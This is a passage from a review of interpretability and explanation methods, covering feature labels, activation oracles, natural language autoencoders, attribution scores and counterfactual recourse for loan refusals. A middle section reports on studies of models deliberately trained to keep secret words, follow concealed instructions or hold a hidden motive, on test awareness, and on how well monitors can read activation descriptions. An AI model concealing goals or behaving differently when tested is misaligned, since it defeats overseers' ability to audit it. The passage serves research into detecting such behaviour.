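3. Ask GPT-3.5 to use the label to predict the feature's responses to ten other pieces, five with strong responses and five chosen at random.
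4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. This is the label's score.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses a simpler test. A model reads a feature's label and judges whether the feature responds anywhere in a passage. The score is the share of correct judgements.

A label can do well on such tests and still be too general. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) describes a set of labels in which 101 different features are all called "plural nouns". Each label may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell the features apart. The paper proposes testing whether a label distinguishes its feature from the most similar ones. The scores also depend heavily on how researchers set up the test, according to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026).

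Sparse autoencoders are still widely used, and Shone and Dunlap count them among the foundations of most current interpretability tools. But some researchers are returning to neurons, which need no second network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a description using neurons can be as sparse as one using autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls neurons "concisely describable" and tests descriptions of them in several ways, including by checking whether the descriptions predict when a neuron responds.

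Labels for neurons have similar gaps. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in one of Meta's Llama models that pushes the output towards the word "John", whether the name refers to John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic label based on the texts that activate this neuron describes those texts but not the neuron's effect on the output, so it does not mention John.

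The number of labels a person has to read can also be a problem. Inneratom-ai reports that in the model Tigges and colleagues studied, keeping only the 320 most active neurons in each layer's selected parts made predictions just 2.9% worse. Even then, a person would have to read 320 labels per layer for a single token.

### Models that describe activations in words

The newest methods train a language model to describe activations directly, without using a dictionary of features. Their main users so far are developers and auditors.

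In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations. An oracle receives a question in ordinary words, with the activations inserted at marked places in the text. The training data contained about a million examples, including questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting nearby words.

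The researchers then tested the oracle on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. In another, models followed a coded instruction that they would not reveal, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. These are clear improvements, but the oracle is still wrong too often for a non-specialist to rely on it.

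Oracles also invent details or give vague answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) partly remedied this by asking for ten answers in each case and keeping only the cases where at least eight agreed. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. The filter kept 19.4% of the cases, and the agreed answers were right 94.3% of the time. An interface that used this filter would usually have to show the message "no reliable answer". Asking the oracle how sure it is would not work as well, because *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence reveals little about whether it is correct.

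Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trains two models together. The verbalizer takes an activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. Nobody has to supply correct descriptions for this stage, although both models are first trained on summaries written by Claude.

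Anthropic tested the method on a version of its Claude Haiku 3.5 model that it had trained to have a hidden motive. An auditor without access to the training data that created the motive found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new descriptions and in less than 3% without them. But the descriptions can contain made-up details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not include it. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them in other ways.

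Later tests explain why the themes are more reliable than the details. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one specific claim in a description at a time and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of the claims. The true figure is probably higher because the test misses some cases, but training does little to discourage a false detail that the reconstructor can ignore.

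Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the example of a text about a Korean language event that mentioned gift cards from Cornell. The description correctly identified an event about Korean at an American university, but named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. When the researchers penalised false claims throughout training, the description changed to "likely university setting", which removed the error but still didn't name Cornell. Applying the penalty only briefly at the end of training worked better, making the descriptions more accurate and only slightly vaguer.

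In the same study, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was usually better at judging a blogger's age, a book's period or a writer's native language from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The activations contained information that was missing from the model's direct answers. This advantage may not hold for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

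Some claims in these descriptions are harder to check than others. On a popular set of coding problems, Anthropic's descriptions indicated that Claude was aware of being tested in 26% of cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the activations might only record that the text looks artificial or is formatted like a test. The verbalizer, the model that writes the descriptions, may turn "This looks like a test question" into "I am being tested."

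*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether another language model could use these descriptions to tell a true account of a conversation from false ones that differed in one or two details. On a scale where 0% is its score with mismatched descriptions and 100% is a perfect score, it scored 12% for one monitored model and about 25% for another. When it read the conversation itself, it scored between 92% and 100%. When the original text is available, it is therefore better to read that first.

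Descriptions of activations would be most valuable for questions that can't be answered by reading the original text. Denamganaï tested one such case, in which a hint in the prompt sometimes caused a model to choose a particular answer. A simple statistical test on the activations could detect whether the hint had caused the answer, but the written descriptions never mentioned the hint.

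## Why knowing the important features does not settle what to do

American lenders typically base their refusal letters on attributions. According to Cheon and colleagues, they score every input feature with a method such as SHAP or LIME and list the highest-scoring ones as reasons. Suppose the imaginary lender does this for its applicant who is over 60 and has low savings. Age and savings each have a Shapley value of −1/2 compared with an approved applicant, so the letter names both. The applicant can't change their age, so they save until they have $60,000 and reapply. The lender refuses them again because its model rejects everyone over 60.

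The score for savings was correct. In one of the two orders that Shapley's method averages, savings fall while the applicant is still under 60, which turns an approval into a refusal. But this applicant is over 60 and can't change that, so extra savings make no difference to them.

The second letter might be even more confusing. If the lender used its 160 past borrowers as the baseline, savings would score −0.125 on the first application and about +0.16 on the second. The chart would show savings counting in the applicant's favour, even though the lender had refused the application again. Cheon and colleagues call explanations like these "reasons without recourse" and propose scoring features by how often changing them alters the decision.

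### The argument in three steps

The example illustrates a general argument:

1. To choose between actions, a person needs to know what the model would output if something changed, or how likely its present output is to be right.
2. An attribution gives them neither. It divides the gap between one output and a reference output among the input features.
3. So an attribution does not support the choice by itself. The person has to add something, such as knowledge of how the model behaves in other cases or knowledge of the subject.

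The first step does not apply to everyone, because an applicant who only wants to find out whether the lender used their age needs neither kind of knowledge.

The second step is easier to doubt, because people naturally read more into the scores than the definition contains. Cheon and colleagues list two common readings: that a feature with a score of zero can change freely without affecting the output, and that a feature with a larger score contributes more strongly. A doctor may also use the scores to predict how treating the highlighted problem would affect the patient. If such readings were usually right, an attribution would support a decision.

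### When the scores are no better than a coin toss

Bilodeau and colleagues tested readings of this kind mathematically. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the gap from the baseline, as the refused applicant's Shapley values did:

**score₁ + score₂ + … + scoreₚ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline**

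A method is linear if it scores features separately whenever the model treats them separately. If the model adds up one function of income, another of savings and so on, then income must get the score it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

The theorem treats reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. For example, a person may want to know how a small change in their income would affect the model's output. One hypothesis is that the output rises with income, and the other is that it falls. The person knows nothing about the model except the scores, but can use any rule to choose between the hypotheses, including one that involves chance.

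Any such rule has two success rates. Its specificity is how often it answers "rises" when the output does rise, and its sensitivity is how often it answers "falls" when the output does fall. Bilodeau and colleagues measure both rates on the model that is least favourable to the rule, since the person does not know which model the lender has. They prove that:

**specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1**

Someone who ignores the scores can get a total of 1 by tossing a coin (0.5 + 0.5) or by always answering "rises" (1 + 0). No rule based on the scores can get a higher total.

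The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take a continuous range of values around its present one, and part of the baseline lies outside the small range the person is asking about. One past applicant with a very different income is enough to meet the baseline condition. Second, the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in either of the two ways near the person's case and to follow simple bent lines elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. The theorem does not cover the imaginary lender's model, whose inputs are only yes or no, but Bilodeau and colleagues write that the same proof would work for features with more than a few possible values.

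A model with a single feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose an applicant earns $50,000, and the past applicants who make up the baseline earn far more or far less. The lender might be using any of three models, each with income as its only feature. Completeness requires income's score to equal the model's output for this applicant minus its average output over the baseline.

| | Output at $45,000 | Output at $50,000 | Output at $55,000 | Average output for past applicants | Score for income |
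|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Model C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

A raise helps the applicant under model A and hurts them under model B, but income scores +0.2 in both. A raise has the same effect under models A and C, yet income gets opposite scores. The score depends on the model's output for people whose incomes are very different from the applicant's, which has no bearing on this applicant's raise. The proof extends the argument to many features by using models whose output depends on income alone. By linearity, income then gets the same score as in the single-feature model.

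This is a worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for the models lenders train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at the average case. In one very simple family of formulas with a single feature, the score had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

They then ran experiments on eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three were collections of small images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and picked 20 cases. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded how the output changed. This established whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

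Answers to the same questions based on SHAP or integrated gradients were little better than random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, smoothed gradients, and LIME did much better on some of the tables but failed on others. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image results are weaker evidence about heat maps than they may seem, because the questions were about single pixels, while a radiologist looks at whole regions. The results for tables are closer to what a loan applicant wants to know.

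The theorem has limits. If the model is linear, meaning it adds up weighted factors, all of these methods show exactly how it would respond to a change. The gradient is also reliable for a small enough change to a single feature, although SHAP and integrated gradients may still fail for such a change.

Anyone who can run the model can skip the attribution and try the change directly. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input. They test whether changing those features by 5% could move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. By the same formula, five runs are enough for one feature. The imaginary lender would need only one run, with the applicant's savings changed to $60,000. This is easy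 for a lender, but applicants usually cannot run the lender's model.

### Explanations of complicated models

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to other kinds of explanation. It examines how much a person learns from an explanation beyond what they could work out from the output. The person starts with a set of models that the lender might be using. The output rules out some of these, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if it narrows down how the model might treat a random sample of other cases.

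Whether an explanation helps a person decide what to do depends on what they already know about the model. If the lender might be using a decision tree of any depth, SHAP scores are uninformative. If the model could be any smooth function, gradients and most counterfactual explanations are uninformative. A rule such as "applicants like you are refused 95% of the time" is also uninformative unless it has no exceptions. In each case, a complicated enough model can produce the given explanation and still treat everyone else in any way. Collecting more explanations does not help, because this holds for any finite number of them.

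The same explanations become informative if the person knows that the model is simple, for example that a decision tree has only a few levels or that the output cannot change abruptly. Even for a complicated model, a counterfactual explanation would be informative if the software could guarantee that it had found the nearest case with a different outcome, because the person would then know that every closer case has the same outcome as their own. In practice, the software searches for a nearby case and cannot guarantee that it is the nearest.

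Günther and colleagues' result for gradients is consistent with the finding that gradients are reliable for small enough changes, because in a complicated model nobody knows how small is small enough. An applicant who wants to know whether a $5,000 raise would help cannot tell whether the gradient still applies to a change that large.

This standard is strict, because someone who cannot rule anything out with certainty may still be able to judge what is likely. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions based on probability to future work, and their results cover only data in tables. But the results suggest that lenders could improve their explanations now by adding information about how stable the decision is. Suppose the imaginary lender's letter tells an applicant under 60 that they would get the loan with $60,000 in savings. The letter would be more useful if it added that any larger amount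 would also be enough.

### What an explanation adds for a doctor

The doctor wants to know whether the risk score is right for this patient. An attribution cannot settle this on its own, because software computes it only from the scan and the model. Two patients with identical scans would get identical attributions, even if only one of them were ill.

Guo and colleagues use this fact to work out how much an explanation can be worth. Like Harding and colleagues, they begin with a decision problem. They call each possible situation a state and imagine an ideal decision-maker who knows how often each piece of information occurs with each state, updates probabilities correctly and always picks the best action.

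**value of information = average result of the best choices with the information − result of the best choice without it**

The main example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, so its average value is the probability of disease. Suppose not ordering one is always worth 0.5, and a risk score divides patients into two equal groups.

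| | Probability of disease | Value of a biopsy | Value of not testing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk half | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | Biopsy |
| Lower-risk half | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Don't test |
| Any patient, without the risk score | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Don't test |

Without the risk score, the doctor tests nobody and gets 0.5 on average. With it, the doctor gets 0.7 for half of the patients and 0.5 for the rest, an average of 0.6, so the score is worth 0.1.

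Suppose an explanation raises the doctor's estimate for one higher-risk patient from 0.7 to 0.8. The doctor was going to order the biopsy anyway, so the explanation adds nothing, even if the doctor understands it perfectly and the new estimate is more accurate. An explanation has value here only if it moves some patients across the threshold of 0.5. For example, if new information split the higher-risk patients into two equal groups with probabilities of 1.0 and 0.4, the doctor would stop testing the second group, and the average result would rise from 0.6 to 0.625.

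Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation cannot supply such information to an ideal decision-maker who already has the scan and the risk score. Since software computes the explanation from those two things, anyone who has them could in principle compute it too. Seeing it does not change the probability of disease:

**P(disease | scan, score, explanation) = P(disease | scan, score)**

The probabilities stay the same, so the best choices and their average result do too. By the same reasoning, the risk score itself does not help an ideal decision-maker who has the model's complete input.

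An ideal decision-maker would have to know how every possible scan relates to disease, and no real doctor does. If an explanation that highlights important features helps, it does so by making up for human limits. A doctor may overlook part of a scan, and highlighting may draw attention to it. A tired or hurried doctor may choose badly despite having all the facts, and can use the explanation to check whether the model relied on medically relevant features.

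Both of these doctors know something about medicine. Guo and colleagues also consider a person who knows nothing about how the inputs or the model's predictions relate to the truth. An explanation helps this person only if it directly contains information about the answer, such as the probability that the model is right, because they have nothing to compare it with. Someone asking a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together may be close to this position.

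### Three ways to measure an explanation's value

Guo and colleagues turn this theory into three measurements.

| Measurement | What it compares | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | An ideal decision-maker with the complete input, and one who knows only how common each state is | The most that any explanation could be expected to help |
| Human-complementary value | An ideal decision-maker with the complete input, and one who sees only what people decided without the explanation | How much useful information people are still missing |
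| Behavioural value | Real people with the explanation, and real people without it | How much the explanation actually helps |

The theoretic value depends only on the decision, so researchers can calculate it before they build an explanation or recruit participants. If it is close to zero, they have little reason to expect any explanation to help. Researchers have to measure the behavioural value in an experiment, and it can be negative.

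Guo and colleagues tried the first two measurements on chest X-rays from a large hospital database. The state was whether the patient's blood tests indicated heart trouble, and the payoffs were the same as in the biopsy example. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the result without any information about the patient, so there was room for explanations to help.

Next they measured how much information four types of explanation contained on their own. Two were attributions, from LIME and SHAP, and the other two showed the most similar past case with either the same prediction or a different one. Similar cases contained more information than attributions, but all four contained far less than the scans. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, and the explanations alone provided little of it. To benefit much from any of them, a doctor would still have to get the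 information from the scan. However, no doctors took part, and the researchers inferred what a doctor would have decided by applying a set of rules to written radiology reports.

The researchers got a different result with labelled internal features. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. A third model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for a person and judged whether a sample of text came from the model trained on toxic comments. It could also see labels for up to five internal features that a sparse autoencoder had found. Three labels contained nearly all the information that an ideal judge could use. One or two labels did not improve Qwen3-14B's accuracy, and three, four and five labels improved it by 2, 3 and 4 percentage points. Qwen3-14B therefore left most of the available information unused, and the study does not show whether people would do better.

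Comparing the measurements can show why an explanation fails. The X-ray explanations contained too little information, while the labels contained enough but the judge could not use it well. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments with people. Explanations helped people spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly unaided, but hardly helped them judge whether a product review was positive.

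### What people ask for

For *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. In a survey, the users said they were curious about almost every aspect of the app's AI, but many would not have made much effort to learn more. When discussing how they used the app, all of them wanted practical information. Eight wanted to know how confident the app was. Others wanted help checking its answers, such as being shown when in a recording it had detected a particular bird.

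Some users had already cut a recording short or removed the location to see how the answer changed. This is a small version of the direct testing that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and it works because anyone with the app can run it as often as they like.

Kim and colleagues then showed the users mock-ups of four kinds of explanation for three of the app's identifications, two of which were wrong. Opinions on heat maps were the most divided. A common complaint was, "It's just highlighting the bird." One user asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Another asked how a heat map would change what they did: "Does it make you take a different photo?"

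But heat maps did help some users see where the app had gone wrong. It had mistaken a marsh wren for a house wren. One user knew that a white eyebrow distinguishes the two and noticed that the heat map did not highlight it, so the app had apparently missed it. This fits Guo and colleagues' account of how an explanation can help someone who already knows the subject.

Fourteen of the 20 participants preferred explanations that matched parts of their photo to typical parts of the species, and fourteen hoped the explanations would teach them to identify birds without the app. These preferences were about mock-ups, and misidentifying a bird does little harm. Nobody tested whether the favoured explanations led to better identifications.

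When the stakes are higher, people ask about more than the model. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave 24 people with little or no experience of AI half an hour to question a researcher about one of two systems. One predicted how likely jobseekers in Austria were to find work, and the other was a wristband that monitors older people and detects falls. The participants, who included jobseekers, job counsellors, retired people and care workers, had to vote on whether to adopt the system.

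Participants asked 31 questions about which features the system used and why. Of these, 28 concerned the employment system, and most came up before participants had seen a list of suggested questions. But they asked more about other topics, with 51 questions about errors, limitations and reliability, and 89 about how people and organisations would use the system. One job counsellor asked what options there were for correction, and a jobseeker asked, "Is there such a thing as a right of appeal?" Some wanted the researcher's verdict instead of more information, including one who began with "Would you have said yes to this system?"

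The questions ranged this widely partly because participants were voting on whether a whole system should exist, which raises more questions than a single refusal letter does. Still, a list of features would have left most of their questions unanswered. Better answers did not always make participants feel better informed. Most rated their understanding the same before and after, and several rated it lower. One said that talking about the system had made them realise they did not understand it.

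Newer studies suggest that people want explanations mainly when they have a use for them. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026), people solved problems with an AI that made some of the moves. Five participants said it needed to explain itself better, and one wanted a commentary on its moves "so you can pick up where it left off". *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) examined the risks that chatbot users report and found that only 1.23% concerned unexplained or unusable outputs. Many users cared about an explanation only when the stakes were high and they needed to check the answer. One user guessed that most people want "summaries, not the entire thinking logic". But people who don't complain may still need explanations, because they have no reason to ask for one if they don't suspect an error.

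People also use the explanation they have to answer questions it does not address. *Explanation Navigator* examined this in interviews. Participants had two minutes to study an explanation, then tried to answer four questions using only what it contained. The researchers chose the questions so that no single explanation could answer all four, and watched whether participants noticed that information was missing or made assumptions instead.

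### What a list of features is good for

Defenders of attributions can reply that refusal letters are also meant to expose discrimination and errors in the data. The imaginary lender's letter gave the older applicant no useful advice on getting a loan, but it showed them that the lender had used their age.

A SHAP score can still help an applicant who wants to complain about age discrimination, because they need to know whether the lender used their age, not what would happen if they were younger. In the version of SHAP that fills in missing features independently of the others, a feature that the model ignores always scores exactly zero. If the lender calculates the scores exactly, any nonzero score means that the model uses the feature somewhere. Another version can give large scores to features that the model ignores, as Bilodeau and colleagues note, so the applicant would also need to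 know which version the lender used.

A score of zero is much weaker evidence about whether the model uses a feature. The lender's model refuses everyone over 60, but when a refused applicant under 60 is compared with an approved one, age gets a score of zero because neither is over 60. An inspector who saw only that applicant's letter might wrongly conclude that the model ignores age.

Attributions can also help people find mistakes in their records. Suppose a letter gives missed payments as the main reason for a refusal, and the applicant has never missed one. They can ask the lender to correct the record without knowing anything else about the model. A list of the information the lender used would reveal the same mistake, but attribution scores help the applicant decide what to check first. Someone has to run the model again to find out whether the correction changes the decision.

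Engineers can use attributions as clues. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm. If a heat map leads an engineer to suspect that a model relies on a hospital's watermark, the engineer can remove the watermark and see whether the output changes. A patient or loan applicant with a similar suspicion usually has to ask someone else to check.

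That dependence matters most when the company has something to hide. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that a company can develop a model and its explanations together so that the explanations always look harmless. A letter that lists age is useful to an applicant who suspects discrimination, but a letter that omits it does not prove that the lender treated them fairly.

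## Explanations for people who want a decision changed

A refused applicant who wants a different decision needs to know what would have changed it. A counterfactual explanation describes a version of the application that the model would have approved, for example: "We would have approved your loan if you earned $51,000 a year instead of $48,000." It does not explain how the model works or score any features.

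### Searching for the nearest approval

Software finds this version by trying altered copies of the application, keeping those that get a different output, and choosing the one closest to the original. Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and Stamou (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, define it as:

**x′ = the z with the smallest distance from x, among all z for which f(z) ≠ f(x)**

Here x is the application, f is the model and x′ is the counterfactual. Someone has to decide how to measure distance, because dollars and years have no common unit. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Singh, Dourish and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual solution, which dates from 2017. The software divides each change by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adds up the results.

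The advice depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a lender's model gives one point for every $1,000 of income and one for every $1,000 of debt repaid, and an applicant is 10 points short. If the software changes as few features as possible, the advice will be to earn $10,000 more or to repay $10,000. If it minimizes the sum of the squared changes, the advice will be to do $5,000 of each, because 5² + 5² is 50 while 10² is 100. If the applicant has $10,000 in the bank and no prospect of a raise, only repaying the full $10,000 is practical, but neither method takes this into account.

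The applicant may also be unable to become the nearest approved version. For the imaginary lender's applicant who is over 60 and has low savings, the search can only return someone richer and younger. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues separate two requirements. A counterfactual is plausible if such a person could exist, which rules out an age of −1 and makes a teacher earning $1 million doubtful. It is actionable if this applicant could become that person. The richer, younger applicant is plausible, since many people are under 60, but not actionable, since the older applicant can't get younger.

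### Ruling out impossible advice

A method from 2019 adds the missing information to the search. Developers list the changes that each applicant could make and give each one a cost. The software then looks for the cheapest permitted change that leads to approval:

**minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a being a permitted change for x**

Cheon and colleagues describe the kinds of rules that developers can write.

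| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Some features cannot change | Age stays as it is |
| Some can change in only one direction | A record of a recent payment can appear but not disappear |
| Some take only certain values | The number of late payments is a whole number |
| Some categories exclude each other | A person owns, rents or has another arrangement |
| Some features limit others | Someone without a savings account has no savings balance |
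| Some changes bring others with them | Two more years of account history make a person two years older |

The last rule deals with causes, which a plain search ignores. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of advising someone to lower their income while increasing their savings. Each change is possible on its own, but savings usually come out of income, so the two are hard to make together.

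Causal recourse addresses this by searching for actions the applicant could take instead of finished applications. The software uses a causal model to work out what else an action would change, then checks whether the lender's model would approve the resulting application. In Beckers's example, it would account for a raise also increasing savings. The method requires a lot of computing and a good causal model.

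No list of rules can cover everything in an applicant's life. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) describes a hypothetical parent whose childcare duties prevent them from working more shifts. This parent can't follow advice to earn $10,000 more, but might be able to use less of their credit limit by paying for some purchases with a debit card. Some programs therefore offer several counterfactuals, so that at least one is more likely to suit the applicant.

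### Responsiveness scores

Cheon and colleagues keep the familiar format of a refusal letter, a short list of features, but choose the features by scoring how often changing each one would lead to approval.

The calculation starts with the feature's reachable set. This contains every version of the application that the person could reach by changing that feature, together with any changes that necessarily follow from it. The software runs the model on each version:

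**responsiveness score = approved versions in the reachable set ÷ all versions in the reachable set**

Their example is a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor, whom a model has refused.

| Feature changed | Reachable versions | Model's decision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 2 loans | Approve | 2/3 |
| | 1 loan | Refuse | |
| | 0 loans | Approve | |
| Guarantor | 3 loans and a guarantor | Approve | 1 |
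| Age | None | | 0 |

A letter based on these scores would list the guarantor first and the loans second, and would leave out age.

If every feature scores zero, either no changes would get the applicant approved or the applicant needs to change several features at once. Both features score zero for the imaginary lender's applicant who is over 60, and no combination of changes would help. For an applicant under 60 with low savings, savings would score 1.

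The score treats all reachable versions as equally likely, although people try the easiest changes first. It also doesn't show which changes work. The 24-year-old would get the loan after repaying one of their three existing loans but not after repaying two, and they would not learn this from a letter that only said "number of loans". The rules rule out only changes that are impossible for everyone, so a feature may score 1 even though this applicant knows nobody who would act as a guarantor.

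When a feature has too many possible values to list, the software takes a sample. Cheon and colleagues used 500 versions per feature in one test. If the model rejects all 500, the lender can be 99% confident that no more than about 1% of the reachable versions would succeed.

### How often refusal letters name a useful feature

Cheon and colleagues then measured how often current methods give applicants something they can use. They trained models on three public lending datasets and wrote an explanation for each applicant the models rejected. Each explanation named up to four features, the number the American consumer finance regulator recommends. They called a feature responsive if changing it alone could lead to approval.

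The table shows results for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted factors. All the table's percentages are shares of refused applicants. In the HELOC data, which FICO released on credit secured on people's homes, the model refused 56.1% of 5,842 people.

| | HELOC | German credit | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could succeed by changing one feature | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
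| Needed to change several at once | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Had no route to approval | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| SHAP named no responsive feature | 77.3% | 100.0% | 46.8% |
| LIME named no responsive feature | 92.7% | 91.7% | 65.5% |

In the HELOC data, 59.0% of refused applicants could not succeed by changing a single feature, so even a perfect list would have named no responsive feature for them. SHAP named at least one for 22.7% of refused applicants, a little over half of those who had one. LIME did so for 7.3%, fewer than one in five of those who had one. The German data are clearer evidence against SHAP, because almost three quarters of refused applicants had a responsive feature and SHAP never named one.

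Removing age and other unchangeable features from the list only reduced SHAP's share of useless explanations from 77.3% to 70.3% on the HELOC data. People could change many of the remaining features without changing the decision.

The lender's choice of model mattered too. When Cheon and colleagues replaced logistic regression on the HELOC data with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, the share of refused applicants with no route to approval rose from 22.2% to 53.1%. No explanation can give these people recourse from that lender, but the lender could consider recourse when choosing a model.

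Explanations based on responsiveness scores named only responsive features because of how the method selects them. The study involved no real applicants, and its rules about what people can change were generous. It shows that common methods often name the wrong features, but not how many people would get a loan if lenders switched methods.

Even a feature that could change the decision can mislead someone who doesn't know how far to change it, or in which direction. In a further test on the Give Me Some Credit data, one applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The XGBoost model would have approved them at 66%, rejected them at 55%, and approved them again below about 50%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month and would have got the loan only by earning at least $581 less. Fewer than 7% of SHAP and LIME explanations named even one feature that would get the applicant approved at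 every value past some threshold in the expected direction.

A lender could avoid both problems by using a model in which a higher income never counts against anyone. Otherwise the letter has to give exact figures, as a counterfactual explanation does.

### Telling people what to do

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for an applicant to get another decision, but not how to bring that about. Directive explanations add actions the applicant could take. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, a customer called Evan earns $30,000 a year and has asked for a loan of $12,500. The model would approve him if he earned more than $42,000. A counterfactual explanation gives him that figure. A specific directive adds one action, such as finding a second job, while a generic directive suggests only a type of action.

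Planning software could produce directives by searching for a series of actions that leads from the applicant's present situation to the counterfactual. Each action has a cost and a probability of working, since someone who applies for a promotion may not get it. The researchers built a trial version of such a planner but wrote the explanations in the experiment by hand.

In one study, 54 people acted as loan officers and ranked three explanations for each of 15 customers. Specific directives came first in 49% of the 810 rankings, generic directives in 26%, and plain counterfactuals in 25%. The preference for specific directives was weaker when the advice concerned income. Several participants found it condescending to tell a customer to get a better job, and one pointed out that he might not be able to. Participants judged the explanations as the people giving them, so the study did not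 measure what recipients prefer.

In *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, Langer and Valera (2024) asked 138 participants to imagine that five banks had refused them a home loan and to read a letter from each. One letter gave no explanation. In two, the bank attributed the refusal to an insufficient bank balance or monthly income. In the other two, the bank said the applicant would have a better chance with 10% more income or a 10% smaller loan.

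Participants rated their reactions on scales from 1 to 5. Letters with any explanation scored about one point higher for fairness than the letter without one. Letters with advice scored 0.32 points higher for fairness than letters that only named a reason, and 0.63 points higher for how actionable they seemed. Participants thought the advice to borrow less was easier to follow than the advice to earn more, but that advice made the bank less attractive to them. The researchers suggest that people had asked for the original amount because they needed it.

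Because of a design mistake, one letter mentioned the bank balance instead of the loan amount, so the reasons and the advice did not cover the same features. The letters with advice also contained more information, which may be why people liked them. More importantly, the study measured how people felt about an imagined refusal. A bank could improve its ratings with advice that does not work, at least until customers follow it and reapply. Langer and Valera warn that people may react especially badly to a second refusal.

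### Testing whether the advice works

Upadhyay and colleagues tested whether explanations lead to successful applications. Participants acted as career counsellors for students an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each course added one star. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters. The student was struggling to pay rent, so the aim was to get them accepted as soon as possible, and participants earned a larger bonus for faster plans.

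In one experiment, the employer gave feedback as either a counterfactual, which showed one set of stars that would have succeeded, or a ranked list of the three most important skills. Two further experiments compared the ranked list with a bar chart of each skill's importance and with a pair of counterfactuals. About 100 people took part in each.

The researchers also varied the timetable. In some cases, a student could follow the feedback exactly and finish in two semesters, the fastest possible. In others, following it took three semesters, although another plan would have taken two. The employer's model did not account for the timetable or the rent. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the explanation named on the left and the second is for the ranked list.

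| | Applications accepted | Semesters when the timetable suited the feedback | Semesters when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 |
| Bar chart | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 |

Participants shown a single counterfactual did not get significantly more students accepted than those shown the list, and their plans were much slower when the timetable clashed with the feedback. Most of them copied the counterfactual's courses exactly, even though they knew the student was short of time. Participants with the list were more willing to skip a skill that the college taught only late in the year. Showing two counterfactuals raised acceptance considerably but did not make plans faster when neither counterfactual fitted the timetable.

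About three quarters of participants in each experiment preferred the other explanation to the list. They liked the counterfactuals for being specific. One participant who preferred the list said it "feels more like advice". A lender that chose its letters by customer preference would therefore have rejected the list, even though it led to the fastest plans.

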